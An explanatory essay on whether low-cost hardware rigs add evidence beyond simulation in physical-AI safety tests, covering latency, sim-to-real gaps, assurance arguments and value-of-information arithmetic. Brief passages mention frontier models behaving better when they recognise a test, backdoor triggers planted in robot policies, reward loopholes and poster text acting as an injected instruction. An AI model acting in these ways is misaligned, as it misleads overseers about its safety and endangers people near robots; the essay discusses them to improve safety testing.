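# Whether low-cost hardware testbeds add scientific information beyond software simulation in AI safety experiments

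## Simulators, hardware rigs and the gap between them

Physical AI is the common name for AI systems that act on the world through motors or other actuators, such as robots, drones, self-driving cars and automated laboratories. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines it by continuous feedback, in which a system repeatedly perceives the world and acts on it. Testing whether such a system is safe usually requires a stand-in for the target system, the machine that people will eventually use, because the target system may not exist yet and a failed test on it could hurt someone.

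A safety experiment can test a system in a simulator or on a rig. A simulator is software that computes how a modelled world responds to the system under test. A rig is a small physical apparatus with sensors and actuators whose parts cost up to about 5,000 dollars. The same controller often behaves differently on the two, and the difference on a given task is the sim-to-real gap. The gap matters for safety because it can produce a false pass, a test result that looks safe although the safety claim is false. The physical world can affect a result through timing, through sensing, and through actuation and contact. About a tenth of a second of a toy car's driving involves all three.

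### One control cycle of a small car

*A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer, 2026) describes a camera car that costs about 235 dollars, not counting the desktop computer that runs its neural network. The car sends pictures to the desktop over Wi-Fi, the neural network turns them into steering and speed commands, and a microcontroller on the chassis drives the wheels. The team logged the time of each stage for 528 frames while the neural network was driving.

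The cycle starts with exposure, when a real sensor gathers light over some milliseconds. Motion during that time blurs the picture, and many sensors read the picture out row by row, which bends moving edges. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how simulated and real robots differ, reports that many fast simulators use an ideal pinhole camera with neither effect. Simulated noise, if there is any, often follows a bell curve of fixed width, while real sensor noise changes with light, temperature and movement. Exposure also takes time that is hard to log. Couto and colleagues measured 27 ms from camera to desktop using timestamps, but 65 ms when they pointed the camera at a millisecond clock on a screen. The 38 ms difference includes the screen's own delay, so it is only an upper limit on the exposure time.

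The picture then crosses the Wi-Fi link, which accounts for much of those 27 ms. The car's software drops late frames, and in the worst session more than a second passed between consecutive frames. Communication inside a simulator is nearly perfect by comparison.

On the desktop, unpacking the picture takes under a millisecond. The picture then waits a median of 13 ms to be processed, and the network takes 2.5 ms to compute a command. In many simulators, neither the wait nor the computation takes any simulated time, because the simulated world moves in fixed steps and pauses until the command is ready.

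Commands returned over Wi-Fi in a median of 3.4 ms, but one in twenty took more than 65 ms, and the slowest took 235 ms. This variation in delay between cycles is called jitter, and a simulator with no delay or a constant delay does not reproduce it.

The microcontroller compares each wheel's speed with the commanded speed a hundred times a second and adjusts the power to the motor. A new command takes about 7 ms to change the motor signal, and the wheel then takes more time to respond. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, most simulators model a motor that delivers the requested torque instantly and in exact proportion to the command. Real motors lag, their gears have play, very small commands may not move them, and a drop in battery voltage lowers the available torque. Simulators also simplify the friction between tyre and floor. The log of Couto and colleagues stops at the motor signal,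 so it doesn't include the wheel's response. For scale, *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) reports 15.3 ms between command and motion on a robot arm.

Sensors count the wheels' turns, and the cycle begins again. A simulator stores the car's exact position, but the real car has to estimate it. After loops averaging 7.9 m, the best of four estimation methods missed the starting point by about a metre.

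Latency is the time from a sensor measurement to when the resulting command takes effect. On this car, the median delay from picture to motor signal was 59.5 ms, and the worst was 308 ms. The car drove itself at 0.15 m/s, so it travelled less than a centimetre during the median delay and less than five during the worst. At that speed, the lack of collisions in twelve sessions is not very surprising. At 0.7 m/s, the limit built into the network's output, the car would travel about 22 cm on an outdated picture during the worst delay.

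*Catch Me If You Can* (2026) shows how much delay a simulator can leave out. The same feedback loop took 2.04 ms in simulation and 71.01 ms on a robot. The neural network took 1.95 ms in both, while camera capture and delivery took 62 ms of the robot's total. Some of the delay on a robot comes from software, however. *RIO* (2026) compares two software packages for running robots, using the same small arm, an SO-100, and the same policy (the trained network that picks the actions). The delay from observation to action was 130 ms with one package and 581 ms with the other. A researcher could in principle find such a difference without a physical arm.

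A simulator can also represent delay if someone adds it. *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) found a timing failure entirely in software, on moving manipulation tasks. Completion stayed near 88% up to five times the base decision delay, then fell to 52% at ten times and 28% at twenty. The hard part is knowing which delay to enter, and a physical measurement provides it. *SLIM* (2025), a project on a four-legged robot that handles objects, measured camera delays of 30 to 40 ms and trained its policies in a simulator with delays drawn at random from 30 to 50 ms. A simulator whose delays, noise or actuator response come from hardware measurements is a calibrated simulator. The SLIM team also tried adding delay to the robot's slower, high-level decisions, saw no drop in performance, and left that delay out of training.

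Adding one measured delay to a simulation may not be enough to make it match the hardware. In a simulated copy of their track, Couto and colleagues found a mean error from the route of 2.2 cm with no delay and about 2.4 cm with the measured camera-link delay. The physical car's mean error on the four routes was 3.9 to 6.5 cm. If the two error measures are comparable, most of the difference comes from something else, which could include the delays after the camera link.

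### Four kinds of test, and the real thing

Two kinds of test fall between a pure simulation and a complete robot. In a software-in-the-loop test, the software that will be deployed runs against a simulated world. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, real devices or controllers connect to a partly simulated world. The toy car could be tested in any of these ways. If only its neural network drives a simulated car, the test is an ordinary simulation. If the desktop's full program runs against that simulated car, including its queues and message handling, the test is software-in-the-loop. Connecting the real chassis controller makes it hardware-in-the-loop, while the physical car on its printed track is a rig.

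*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) sets out what evidence each kind of test environment can yield. The table follows that account, with the rig in place of the paper's "testbed".

| Test | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | How a controller behaves over many repeatable variations, without physical risk | That the real world responds as the model does |
| Software-in-the-loop | Integration faults and scheduling problems in the deployed code | How the robot's own processor keeps time under load |
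| Hardware-in-the-loop | Timing of real devices, and their response to injected faults | Behaviour in surroundings that the simulated part omits |
| Rig | That a mechanism works or fails in one complete physical loop | That the result holds for other hardware, loads, speeds or surroundings |
| Supervised trial of the target system | Behaviour under real operating conditions | The cause of a fault that nobody logged |

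The fourth row is easy to forget once a robot is moving on the bench. A rig is physical, but it is still a model of the target system, and sometimes a poor one. A stop command that works on a toy car at 0.15 m/s gives very little information about the stopping distance of a loaded delivery robot, though it may give good information about whether the command gets through when the network link stalls. A simulator with a good model of the delivery robot's brakes could be closer to the target system than any cheap rig.

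### Where the worry came from

Roboticists were debating this in the early 1990s. In *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, a paper for a Paris conference in December 1991, Rodney Brooks discussed evolving robot programs in simulation, where a computer repeatedly keeps and varies the programs that score best. He thought it a "near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones, because real sensors and actuators differ so much from modelled ones. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to two of his other papers, argued that AI research did not need robots at all. It proposed operating systems and databases as test beds, arguing that software experiments take less money, effort and expertise. This argument supports using real software environments, but it doesn't address whether simulated robots reliably predict how physical ones behave.

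In *Noise and the reality gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested how closely a robot's behaviour matched its simulation. They built a simulator of the Khepera, a two-wheeled cylindrical robot less than 6 cm across, from measurements of its real sensors and motors. In the simulator, they evolved small neural networks to avoid obstacles or to seek a lamp, with no noise, noise at the level they had measured, or twice that level. They did five runs for each combination of task and noise level, then loaded the thirty resulting networks onto the physical robot and scored out of ten how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

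| Task | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Seeking light | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

One network from the noise-free simulator scored well by turning exactly ninety degrees at every obstacle and circling the room forever. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted out of the pattern and hit things on the side where its network was blind. Too much noise in the simulator also caused problems. A light-seeker from the double-noise setting relied on the extra noise to move forwards, so the real robot jittered on the spot and sometimes backed into the wall.

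Jakobi and colleagues read their results as a qualified defence of simulation, which seems right. The marks were their own subjective judgements, each average covered only five runs, and they say that the Khepera is probably far easier to simulate than many other robots. Still, every network's behaviour on the real robot bore some resemblance to its behaviour in simulation, so Brooks's near certainty did not hold for this robot and these tasks.

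By the time of *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013), the phrase was a standard term for the difference in performance between a simulation and the real device. Aljalbout and colleagues now keep two things apart that the phrase tends to run together. They use "reality gap" for the difference between the two environments and "performance gap" for the difference in one policy's results:

G = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

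Here π is the policy, J is the average total reward it earns in each environment, with later rewards counting for less, and G is the sim-to-real gap expressed as a score. G can stay small even when the environments differ in many ways, provided the policy is robust to the differences, so a long list of things a simulator omits does not by itself discredit a simulated result. The formula has a weakness for safety work because it compares averages, which can agree even when one environment contains a rare and dangerous failure that the other lacks.

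### Safety experiments that might use a rig

Reward misspecification occurs when a system can earn the reward a designer wrote without doing what the designer wanted. Simulated rewards often rely on information that no robot has, such as an exact record of every collision. On a rig, the reward has to come from sensors, so a system can also earn it by fooling a sensor. Simulators have loopholes too, such as the one the ninety-degree turner exploited, so a researcher who catches a system cheating in simulation should check whether the trick would work outside that simulator.

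Experiments on stop and shutdown mechanisms test whether a machine halts when it should. The toy car has a watchdog, a timer in the chassis controller that sets the speed to zero if no fresh command arrives for 500 ms. It fired during the longest gap in the pictures. A simulator can check the timer's logic but cannot establish how fast a physical relay opens. Singh and colleagues also warn that a software stop can wait in the same blocked message queue as everything else, a fault that would not appear in a simulation with perfect communication.

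A monitor is a second program that checks a controller's actions and can block them. In a control loop, it has to be fast. The car's network makes a decision every 100 ms, so a monitor that needs 300 ms would either delay the car's actions or return its result three decisions late.

Robustness experiments change a system's inputs and look for unsafe behaviour. Some changes are unintended physical effects, such as blur or a reflective surface that distorts a laser scanner's reading. Others are attacks, such as text on a poster that a robot's model treats as an instruction.

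The last kind puts a language model in control of a robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes designs ranging from models that choose one ready-made skill at a time to models that write whole control programs. A harmful instruction or a bad plan may be detectable from text alone. But whether the plan leads to harm can depend on the robot's control loop, and a model that writes its answer word by word can add considerable delay to that loop.

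### The two positions

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, announcing their research organisation Convergent Robotics on the Effective Altruism Forum, want to work with real robots from the beginning. Their main reason is that they expect frontier models to learn very soon to associate simulated environments with evaluations, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. A separate argument is that simulators may not reproduce physical details such as friction and camera delay accurately. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical robot policy that passes a large simulated test suite and then makes unsafe contact on a real robot, because the simulator had an idealised gripper and a clock without jitter.

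The other position holds that simulation is the only safe and repeatable way to study many failures. Aljalbout and colleagues say exact repetition is impossible on real robots because their behaviour always varies a little, whereas a simulator can replay the same near-collision a thousand times with one thing changed. Alt and colleagues concede that real-world testing is slow and expensive and that many unsafe scenarios cannot ethically be reproduced. This position is weakest on evidence that simulated results transfer to hardware. Li and colleagues observe that researchers who test in a simulator instead of on the robot rarely measure whether each pass carries over.

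The argument about models that recognise tests is a forecast, and it applies much more to large general models than to a small network that steers a car. It also does not clearly favour low-cost hardware, because a toy car on a printed street map may look just as staged as a rendered one. Alt and colleagues list how to build realistic test environments among the first questions they have to answer. The argument from physics is easier to check, because a researcher can measure a delay or a motor's response, enter it in the simulator, and see whether the safety result changes.

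## Stating the claim and what a hardware result could change

Whether a measured delay matters depends on the claim the researcher wants to support. A physical run adds information about a claim only if at least one possible result would change how strongly a reasonable person believes it. Someone planning a rig can check this before buying parts by writing down the claim, listing the results the rig could give, and asking how each would change their confidence in the claim.

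The toy car's collision-free sessions provide no evidence about whether a delivery robot will stop for a pedestrian, because the car would probably have driven just as well if the robot's brakes didn't work.

The wording of the result needs the same care. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), which proposes stricter written arguments that a system is safe, discusses an analyst who infers reliability from a report that a system passed N tests. Nearly any system eventually passes N tests if nobody counts the failures. The paper therefore changes the wording to N successive demands without a failure, and no other failures. A video of ten clean emergency stops has the same weakness unless the team also states how many stops it attempted.

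### From a test result to a deployment claim

Singh and colleagues distinguish the tested property, P, which is what the system did in the test, from the deployment claim, D, which is what someone wants to conclude about the system in use. People often merge the two. A full statement of P includes the test environment, the scenarios the team ran, the ways the team could intervene, how it measured the outcome and how uncertain the result is. P supports D only as far as six groups of assumptions hold.

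The table lists the six and illustrates each with the same example. A team has tested a stop command on the toy car and wants to claim that the same command will stop a delivery robot.

| Assumption | What has to hold | For the stop command |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The test represents the physical and software processes that matter | The toy car's network link stalls in the way the delivery robot's link does |
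| Coverage | The scenarios include the events and attackers that the claim concerns | The team tried stopping during a stall, on a slope and with a low battery |
| Observability | The instruments record whatever would reveal a failure | The log shows when the wheels stopped, as well as when the command left |
| Containment | Limits on harm hold during the test | A car that ignores the command cannot reach anyone |
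| Transfer | The result carries over from the tested scenarios to the target setting | The delivery robot's controller treats a late command the same way |
| Governance | People know who reviews the records and how the records enter the decision | The reviewer receives the failed runs too |

A rig mainly improves fidelity, and only for the parts of the physical world it contains. It can make observability worse, because a simulator can record every force and position exactly while a rig records only what its sensors pick up. It also adds containment work. A physical run has to meet the same six conditions as a simulated one, but it can fail on different ones.

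Writing the assumptions down also helps researchers trace a surprising result to the assumption that failed. If the arm pressed too hard and the log didn't record it, the observability assumption was wrong. If a collision occurs only when the model's decisions arrive late, the test represented timing incorrectly.

Singh and colleagues add a principle called Channel Specificity, which requires separate validation for each channel the claim depends on. For example, a simulated grasp that looks right on screen provides no evidence about contact force. The principle applies equally to rigs, so even an excellent log of the toy car's delays does not validate its tyres. They also distinguish repeatability from transfer, because a simulator can give the same wrong answer every time.

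### The weakest-link rule and the robot arm

Singh and colleagues combine the evidence by grading it on fifteen dimensions, including sensing, timing, actuator response, and the range of attacks and faults. The grades are Strong, Moderate, Weak and Absent. Strong requires documented measurements that a reviewer can inspect. Moderate means that the capability is plausible and documented but not fully validated. Weak covers partial or indirect evidence. Public evidence that is too thin to grade counts as Absent when someone decides what to claim.

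For a claim D, the reviewer lists the dimensions whose failure would be enough on its own to defeat the argument. The paper calls this list Rel(D). The rule is then

L(D) = the minimum of e(d) over all d in Rel(D)

where e(d) is the grade on dimension d and L(D) is the highest grade the claim may carry.

Their manipulation example applies this to the robot policy that passed its simulated tests and then made unsafe contact. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The developer runs it many times in Isaac Lab, a robot simulator, and checks some tasks with SIMPLER, which compares how policies rank in paired simulated and real trials. The developer then wants to claim that the arm is safe to work beside people.

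The evidence is Strong on observability, control over the scenarios and number of runs. The paired comparison raises transfer to Moderate for ordinary tasks. But nobody has checked how hard the real arm presses or how late its actions arrive when the computer is busy, so contact and timing are Weak. Attack coverage is also Weak, because the tests omitted false depth readings and objects that might trigger a backdoor, a behaviour that an attacker has planted in the model. A backdoored model can perform normally until the trigger object comes into view, so a million ordinary runs might never expose it. The claim about working beside people is Weak. The developer can make only a narrower claim about how the policies compare on ordinary tasks under the paired conditions.

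As a measure of confidence, the rule of taking the minimum is too lenient. If a claim needs several things to be true together, its probability cannot exceed that of the least likely one, and is usually lower. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) work out how much lower for a fragment of an argument about cyber misuse that has seven necessary parts. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, a reviewer needs about 99.3% confidence in each part. If each part stood at 95%, the minimum would still be 95%, but the probability that all seven are true would be about 70% if they are independent, and could be as low as 65% if they aren't. Singh and colleagues present their result only as a cap on what one may claim, and they say that a full set of Strong grades would not prove the claim.

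The minimum rule is too strict for evidence that the claim doesn't need. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes complementary arguments, where each part covers a piece of the claim, from alternative arguments, where each part supports the whole claim separately. Its example of alternative arguments is a system whose fitness for use is supported by both testing and formal verification, a mathematical proof about the software. If the tests turn out to be worthless, the proof still counts. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) draws a similar line and adds that sources for the same claim should accumulate only if they are independent, and should otherwise be averaged. Two measurements of the same delay, one from timestamps and one from a filmed clock, are alternative evidence about timing, so a poor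 measurement shouldn't reduce the confidence that a good one provides. The robot arm claim needs evidence about both timing and contact force, so the minimum makes sense there.

Rel(D) can also change with the design. Suppose the arm has a hardware interlock that cuts its power above a set force, whatever the policy commands. The safety claim then rests mainly on the interlock: whether it measures force correctly, whether it acts in time, and whether cutting the power really makes the arm safe. The policy's perception may no longer belong in Rel(D). Singh and colleagues allow this only if the safety argument doesn't depend on that perception, so an interlock that relies on the same camera, which can be fooled, would not qualify. This case is promising for a low-cost rig because there is much less to test in an interlock than in a policy.

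A simulator with a low grade for transfer can still be useful. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes a method, SureSim, that runs a policy both on the robot and in simulation in a random sample of test environments. It then uses the differences within these pairs to correct the average from a much larger set of simulated runs. The corrected average has a valid confidence interval even if the simulator is biased. Under the weakest-link rule, the paired trials supply the missing transfer evidence, but only for average performance. A claim about working beside people may depend on one rare, hard contact.

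Some cases remain hard to decide, including the robot arm. Three of its dimensions tie at Weak, so all three must improve before the cap rises. A rig that settled the timing question would therefore not change the grade. Whether the rig is worth the money depends on how much of the doubt comes from timing and how serious a mistake would be. The rule includes neither factor.

### What a test is worth

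Suppose that after simulation a team gives its claim a probability of 0.9. Deploying the system has a value of +1 if the claim is true and −20 if it is false, and withholding the system has a value of 0. Deploying now has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so the team should withhold the system. It should deploy only if the probability it gives the claim rises above 20/21, or about 95.2%.

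Now the team considers a rig. The rig passes a true claim 95% of the time. It passes a false claim with probability q, the false-pass rate. If the team deploys after a pass and withholds after a failure, two outcomes contribute to the expected value:

- The claim is true and the rig passes it, with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, which pays 1.
- The claim is false and the rig passes it, with probability 0.1 × q, which costs 20.

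The total is 0.855 − 2q. If this is negative, the team does better by withholding whatever the rig shows, which pays 0. For any rig that passes false claims no more often than true ones, the test is therefore worth

max(0, 0.855 − 2q)

| False-pass rate q | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.8% | 33.3% | 0.655 |
| 0.4 | 95.5% | 42.9% | 0.055 |
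| 0.6 | 93.4% | 52.9% | 0 |
| 0.95 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 |

If one unit is $10,000, the best rig in the table is worth $6,550 and the second is worth $550, before subtracting the cost of building and running each.

In the last two rows, the rig has no value to the team, for different reasons. At q = 0.6 it provides information, since a failure would cut the team's confidence almost in half. But the team was already going to withhold, and a pass doesn't raise its confidence above 95.2%, so neither result changes its decision. At q = 0.95 true and false claims pass equally often, so the test provides no information.

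The expected value of a hardware result is never negative, before counting the cost of the test, because the team can always ignore the result. This follows from a theorem I. J. Good published in 1967, which shows that someone with consistent probabilities and preferences never does worse, in expectation, by looking at free evidence before deciding. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument to a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson and adds that Frank Ramsey had also reached the result in an unpublished note. Rigs cost money, so the team still loses the price of a worthless test.

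Changing either the stakes or the team's starting confidence can change whether a rig is worth using. If the loss from a false claim were 200 instead of 20, the rig would need a false-pass rate below about 4% to have any value. If instead the team started at 97% confidence with the original stakes, it would deploy even without a rig. The rig with q = 0.6, worthless before, would now be worth about 0.19, because a failure would stop a deployment that would otherwise go ahead.

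### When the rig shares the simulator's omission

The relevant false-pass rate, q, is the rig's rate among false claims that have already passed the simulator. A rig's general accuracy can be a very poor guide to q. Suppose there are 100 unsafe controllers, of which the simulator catches 80, and two rigs that each catch 82. The first rig catches the same 80 as the simulator and two of the remaining 20, so it passes 18 of those 20 and q is 0.9. The second catches only 66 of the simulator's 80 but 16 of the remaining 20, so q is 0.2. On the numbers above, the first rig is worth nothing and the second is worth 0.455.

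A hardware rig adds no evidence about a claim if it leaves out the same relevant factor as the simulator. Suppose a simulator treats a delivery robot as unloaded, and the worry is that a full load makes it stop too late. An unloaded toy car has real wheels and motors and runs on a real floor, but it would pass just as often whether or not the loaded robot stops in time. Adding weight to the car might help if its brakes and tyres respond to the load in roughly the way the robot's do, but a better camera or a more realistic street would not.

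Bloomfield and Rushby reach the same result with a measure of evidence due to Kemeny and Oppenheim:

K = (P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Here c is the claim, e is the evidence, and P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. K is near 1 for strong evidence, 0 for useless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. In the paper's example, a program judges whether test results are correct. Its developers checked it thoroughly against the previous version of the system, but some requirements have since changed. The check would have come out well whether or not the program can judge the new requirements, so K is zero. A pass from the rig with q = 0.1 has a K of about 0.81, and a pass from the unloaded toy car has a K of zero.

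The same arithmetic applies to the robot arm, where the weakest-link rule assigned no value to a timing rig. Suppose the rig misses 10% of timing faults and, because it can't detect other faults, passes them 95% of the time. If timing accounts for 80% of the team's remaining doubt, the overall false-pass rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.27, and the rig is worth 0.315. If timing accounts for 60% of the doubt, the rate is 0.44 and the rig is worth nothing. So the rule is too strict in the first case and about right in the second. The rule is a reasonable way to limit what the team claims, but a poor way to choose its next experiment.

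A team can often give only a range for q, say 0.1 to 0.6, and the value of deploying after a pass then runs from 0.655 down to −0.345. A team that plans for the worst case would not deploy even after a pass. *Can free evidence be bad?* also shows that the guarantee in Good's theorem does not extend to people with imprecise probabilities, on several plausible accounts of how they should decide. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these probabilities and recommend judging them as low, medium or high. That seems sensible for most rigs. The break-even point in the example is a false-pass rate of about 43%, and a team can often tell whether its own rate is above or below that by listing the faults it fears and asking whether each would show up on the bench.

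### Why a failure usually tells more than a success

The odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1. With q = 0.4, a pass multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.4, or about 2.4, and a failure divides them by 0.6/0.05, or 12. A failure is much stronger evidence than a pass because safe systems rarely fail on this rig, while unsafe systems pass fairly often.

A failure on a simple rig is usually more informative than a success. A toy track is usually easier than a street, with less weight, lower speed, fewer surprises and nobody running into the road. A controller that fails on the track will probably fail in harder conditions, but success on the track leaves those conditions untested. Safety claims are also usually general. "The robot always stops within half a metre" covers every floor, load and network fault, so one well-understood counterexample refutes it, and no number of clean stops on one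 floor can prove it. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to security, where an attacker needs only one weakness but the defender has to cover them all.

However, a failure does not always shift the odds more than a pass does. If a rig caught nearly every unsafe system, with q at 0.02, a pass would multiply the odds by 47.5 and a failure would divide them by only 19.6. Few cheap rigs are likely to be that good. The more common exception is a rig so poor that safe systems fail on it too. If safe systems passed only half the time, with q still at 0.4, a failure would divide the odds by just 1.2. The team's confidence would drop from 90% to about 88%, a change that would hardly justify building the rig.

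A cheap rig can be harder to control than the target system for reasons unrelated to the claim. A crash during one of the toy car's Wi-Fi stalls would be little evidence about a robot with a wired camera. Slow control software, loose gears, a sagging battery or a badly calibrated camera can also cause failures that the target system would not have.

The scoring can also be wrong. Li and colleagues report that on FailBench, a test of models that judge whether a robot succeeded, the best of thirteen models had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of only 0.77. If a judge with that score were equally accurate on both, it would pass 77% of good runs and 23% of bad ones. The team's test would then be worth 0.233 instead of 0.9, even on an otherwise perfect rig. Li and colleagues also cite an analysis of failed robot episodes that found the scoring rule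 in about a quarter of them contradicted the instruction or required something the instruction didn't mention, so some of those robots may have done exactly what they were told.

A team can often tell which sort of failure it has by fixing the suspected defect and rerunning the test. If the crashes stop with a wired link, the original link caused them, and the team still needs to find out whether the target system ever has gaps that long. If the crashes continue with a better link, a fresh battery and a person checking the scores, the controller is the most likely cause. Either way, knowing the cause gives the team something specific to measure on the target system, which a pass rarely does because it doesn't show which untested conditions to worry about.

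## Checking whether timing matters

Latency is one of the easier causes to check, and much of the checking doesn't need a robot. The first step is to check whether the simulator pauses while the policy computes. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, calls simulators that do this "step-driven". A physical robot keeps moving during that time, so the policy's commands are based on outdated measurements.

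Some recent benchmarks still pause the simulation during inference, the computation that turns an observation into an action. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a set of simulated manipulation tasks, does this and measures task deadlines in simulated time, so a policy could spend several seconds on every decision and still meet a ten-second deadline. *FoveaWAM* (2026) describes two benchmarks with moving objects whose default evaluators also pause. A simulated ball stays in place while a policy computes for 200 ms, although a real ball would have rolled 18 cm.

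A simulator that pauses while the policy computes is fine for many questions. If nothing relevant moves while the robot waits, a slow policy usually only takes longer to finish the task.

### Where the time goes

The parts of latency need very different equipment to measure.

| Part | What takes the time | Smallest set-up that can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Exposing, reading out and delivering a picture | The camera and a visible clock |
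| Preprocessing | Unpacking data, estimating position, waiting in a queue | The robot's computer and recorded sensor data |
| Inference | Computing the action | The robot's computer |
| Communication | Crossing cables, radio links and message queues | The computers and the link, with normal traffic |
| Actuator response | Motor controller, relay, motor and gears reacting | The actuator with its real load |

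Only the last row needs moving parts. For one robot arm, *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports about 30 ms from camera to computer, 5 ms of processing and 5 ms of inference. A team could have measured all 40 ms with the arm switched off. The total excludes the arm's response time, which can be a serious omission on some machines, such as cheap quadrupeds with slow servos.

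The pattern of delays matters as well as the average. A constant delay is the easiest to handle, because an engineer can design or train the controller for it. When the delay varies, which is called jitter, the controller may have no data on how old its latest image is. A missed deadline can also turn a small overrun into a large delay. For example, if a robot accepts new commands only every 50 ms and the controller takes 55 ms to compute one, the robot follows the old command for another 50 ms.

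*Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (Deng and Yang, 2026) tests the effect of jitter, or variation in delay, on teleoperation, in which a follower arm copies a leader arm over a network. Two of the simulated settings have the same average delay, 190 ms, but the delay varies between 170 and 210 ms in one and between 90 and 290 ms in the other. A plain feedback controller had a mean tracking error of 0.24 m in the steadier setting and 0.671 m in the more variable one. The paper's own controller, which predicts the leader's current position from the delayed data, had errors of 0.036 m and 0.037 m. A simulator that modeled only the average delay would have greatly underestimated the plain controller's error in the more variable setting, but would have been accurate enough for the predictive controller.

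### Two calculations before building anything

The simplest check is how far things move before the robot can react:

distance travelled on stale information = speed × latency

At 0.5 m/s with a latency of 0.2 s, the distance covered before the robot responds is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 m, or 10 cm. The speed is relative to whatever the robot is reacting to, so the delay also affects a stationary arm reaching for an object on a moving conveyor belt. Whether the distance matters depends on how much error the task can tolerate. Ten centimetres is probably harmless if the robot has two metres to spare, but too much if it has to place a cup on a small coaster.

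In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested large robot policies in a simulator with controlled delays. In one task, an arm must set a bowl within 3 cm of the centre of a moving plate. At 0.1 m/s, the plate travels 2 cm during a 200 ms delay, which is two-thirds of the tolerance. Even a 100 ms delay cut success from 71.5% to 40.5%. When the targets moved at only 0.001 m/s, a 200 ms delay changed success by only a few percentage points on each of the four tasks.

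Measuring distance alone can miss instability. A robot balancing on two wheels may hardly be moving but can still fall over if its corrections arrive late. Delay causes a similar problem in a shower with a long pipe, where the water stays cold after you turn the tap, so you turn it further and it gets too hot.

The delay margin estimates how much extra delay a feedback loop can take before its corrections start to make the error grow. It depends on two properties of the loop. Imagine that the robot's error swings back and forth, and follow one swing through the controller and the robot's response. At the crossover frequency, the response comes back the same size as the original swing. The phase margin is how much later that response could come back, measured as an angle within one cycle, before it reinforced the swing instead of opposing it. Then

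delay margin = phase margin / crossover frequency

For a phase margin of 0.785 radians (45 degrees) and a crossover frequency of 5 radians per second, the delay margin is 0.785 / 5 = 0.157 s. Equivalently, one cycle at this frequency takes about 1.26 s, and 45 degrees is an eighth of a cycle, so the response can come about 0.157 s later.

An engineer can calculate both properties from a model of the loop or estimate them from measured responses. For example, these figures describe a controller that commands a speed of about seven times the position error per second, driving a motor with a time constant of 0.2 s (the time it takes to get about 63% of the way to a new speed). The calculation already includes the motor's lag, so only the remaining delays count against the 157 ms. These include holding each command until the next one, which adds roughly half a control period on average. If the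 toy car's steering loop had this margin, its median delay of 59.5 ms plus 50 ms for holding commands would fit within it, but a steady delay of 308 ms, its worst measured value, would not.

The formula assumes a constant delay and a loop that behaves roughly linearly. It gives the point at which control breaks down, but performance usually suffers well before that. Lee also warns that smoothing filters add lag without correcting jitter, so a filter meant to steady a robot can use up some of its margin. A neural network that steers from images rarely has one clear crossover frequency, so it is more practical to add delay gradually in a simulator until the policy fails.

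### When hardware changed the conclusion, and when it didn't

ATMO is a 5.5 kg quadrotor that folds in mid-air and lands on its wheels. In *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition*, Mandralis, Murray and Gharib (2025) trained a neural network in a simulator to control the landing. They got it to work on the physical robot only after the simulator included a 20 ms observation delay, which stood in for communication between the onboard computers, and a model of the propeller motors' slow response. Without the hardware tests, the team could easily have trusted a network that didn't work on the robot.

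It is less clear how much of this was due to latency. The paper doesn't report a hardware test that left out the delay but kept the motor model. The motors had a time constant of about 150 ms, so their lag may have mattered more than the 20 ms delay. The team also flew a model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead using equations for the robot. It landed successfully even though it accounted for neither effect, but it hit the ground at 1.0 m/s, compared with 0.5 m/s for the network. The network's flight had larger sideways oscillations, which the team attributes to inaccurate estimates of latency and motor response. The team compared recovery from pushes and from weakened thrusters, the tests closest to a safety claim, only in the simulator.

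Deng and Yang found a much smaller gap between simulation and hardware. They moved their predictive controller from the simulator to a physical Franka Panda arm without retraining it. Under delays of 90 to 290 ms, its mean error rose from 0.037 m in simulation to 0.045 m on the arm, and its maximum error rose from 0.063 m to 0.078 m. The plain controller had already failed in simulation, so the physical run added little to the choice between the two controllers.

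However, Deng and Yang imposed the same delays in both settings, so their experiment could not show whether a real network produces such delays. They also used the manufacturer's calibrated model of the arm in both the simulator and the controller, which they give as one reason for the small gap. The experiment is good evidence that this controller can handle delays of a known size on this arm, but it provides no evidence about delays that nobody thought to include, which may have been the quadrotor's problem.

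The dexterity project isolates the effect of latency more cleanly. Its policies ran smoothly on a physical arm with a total delay of about 40 ms, although their training had not included varied delays. When the team kept the same policy and robot but artificially raised inference time from 5 ms to 60 ms, making the total about 95 ms, the arm jittered and performance fell substantially. A researcher could also have added this delay to a simulator.

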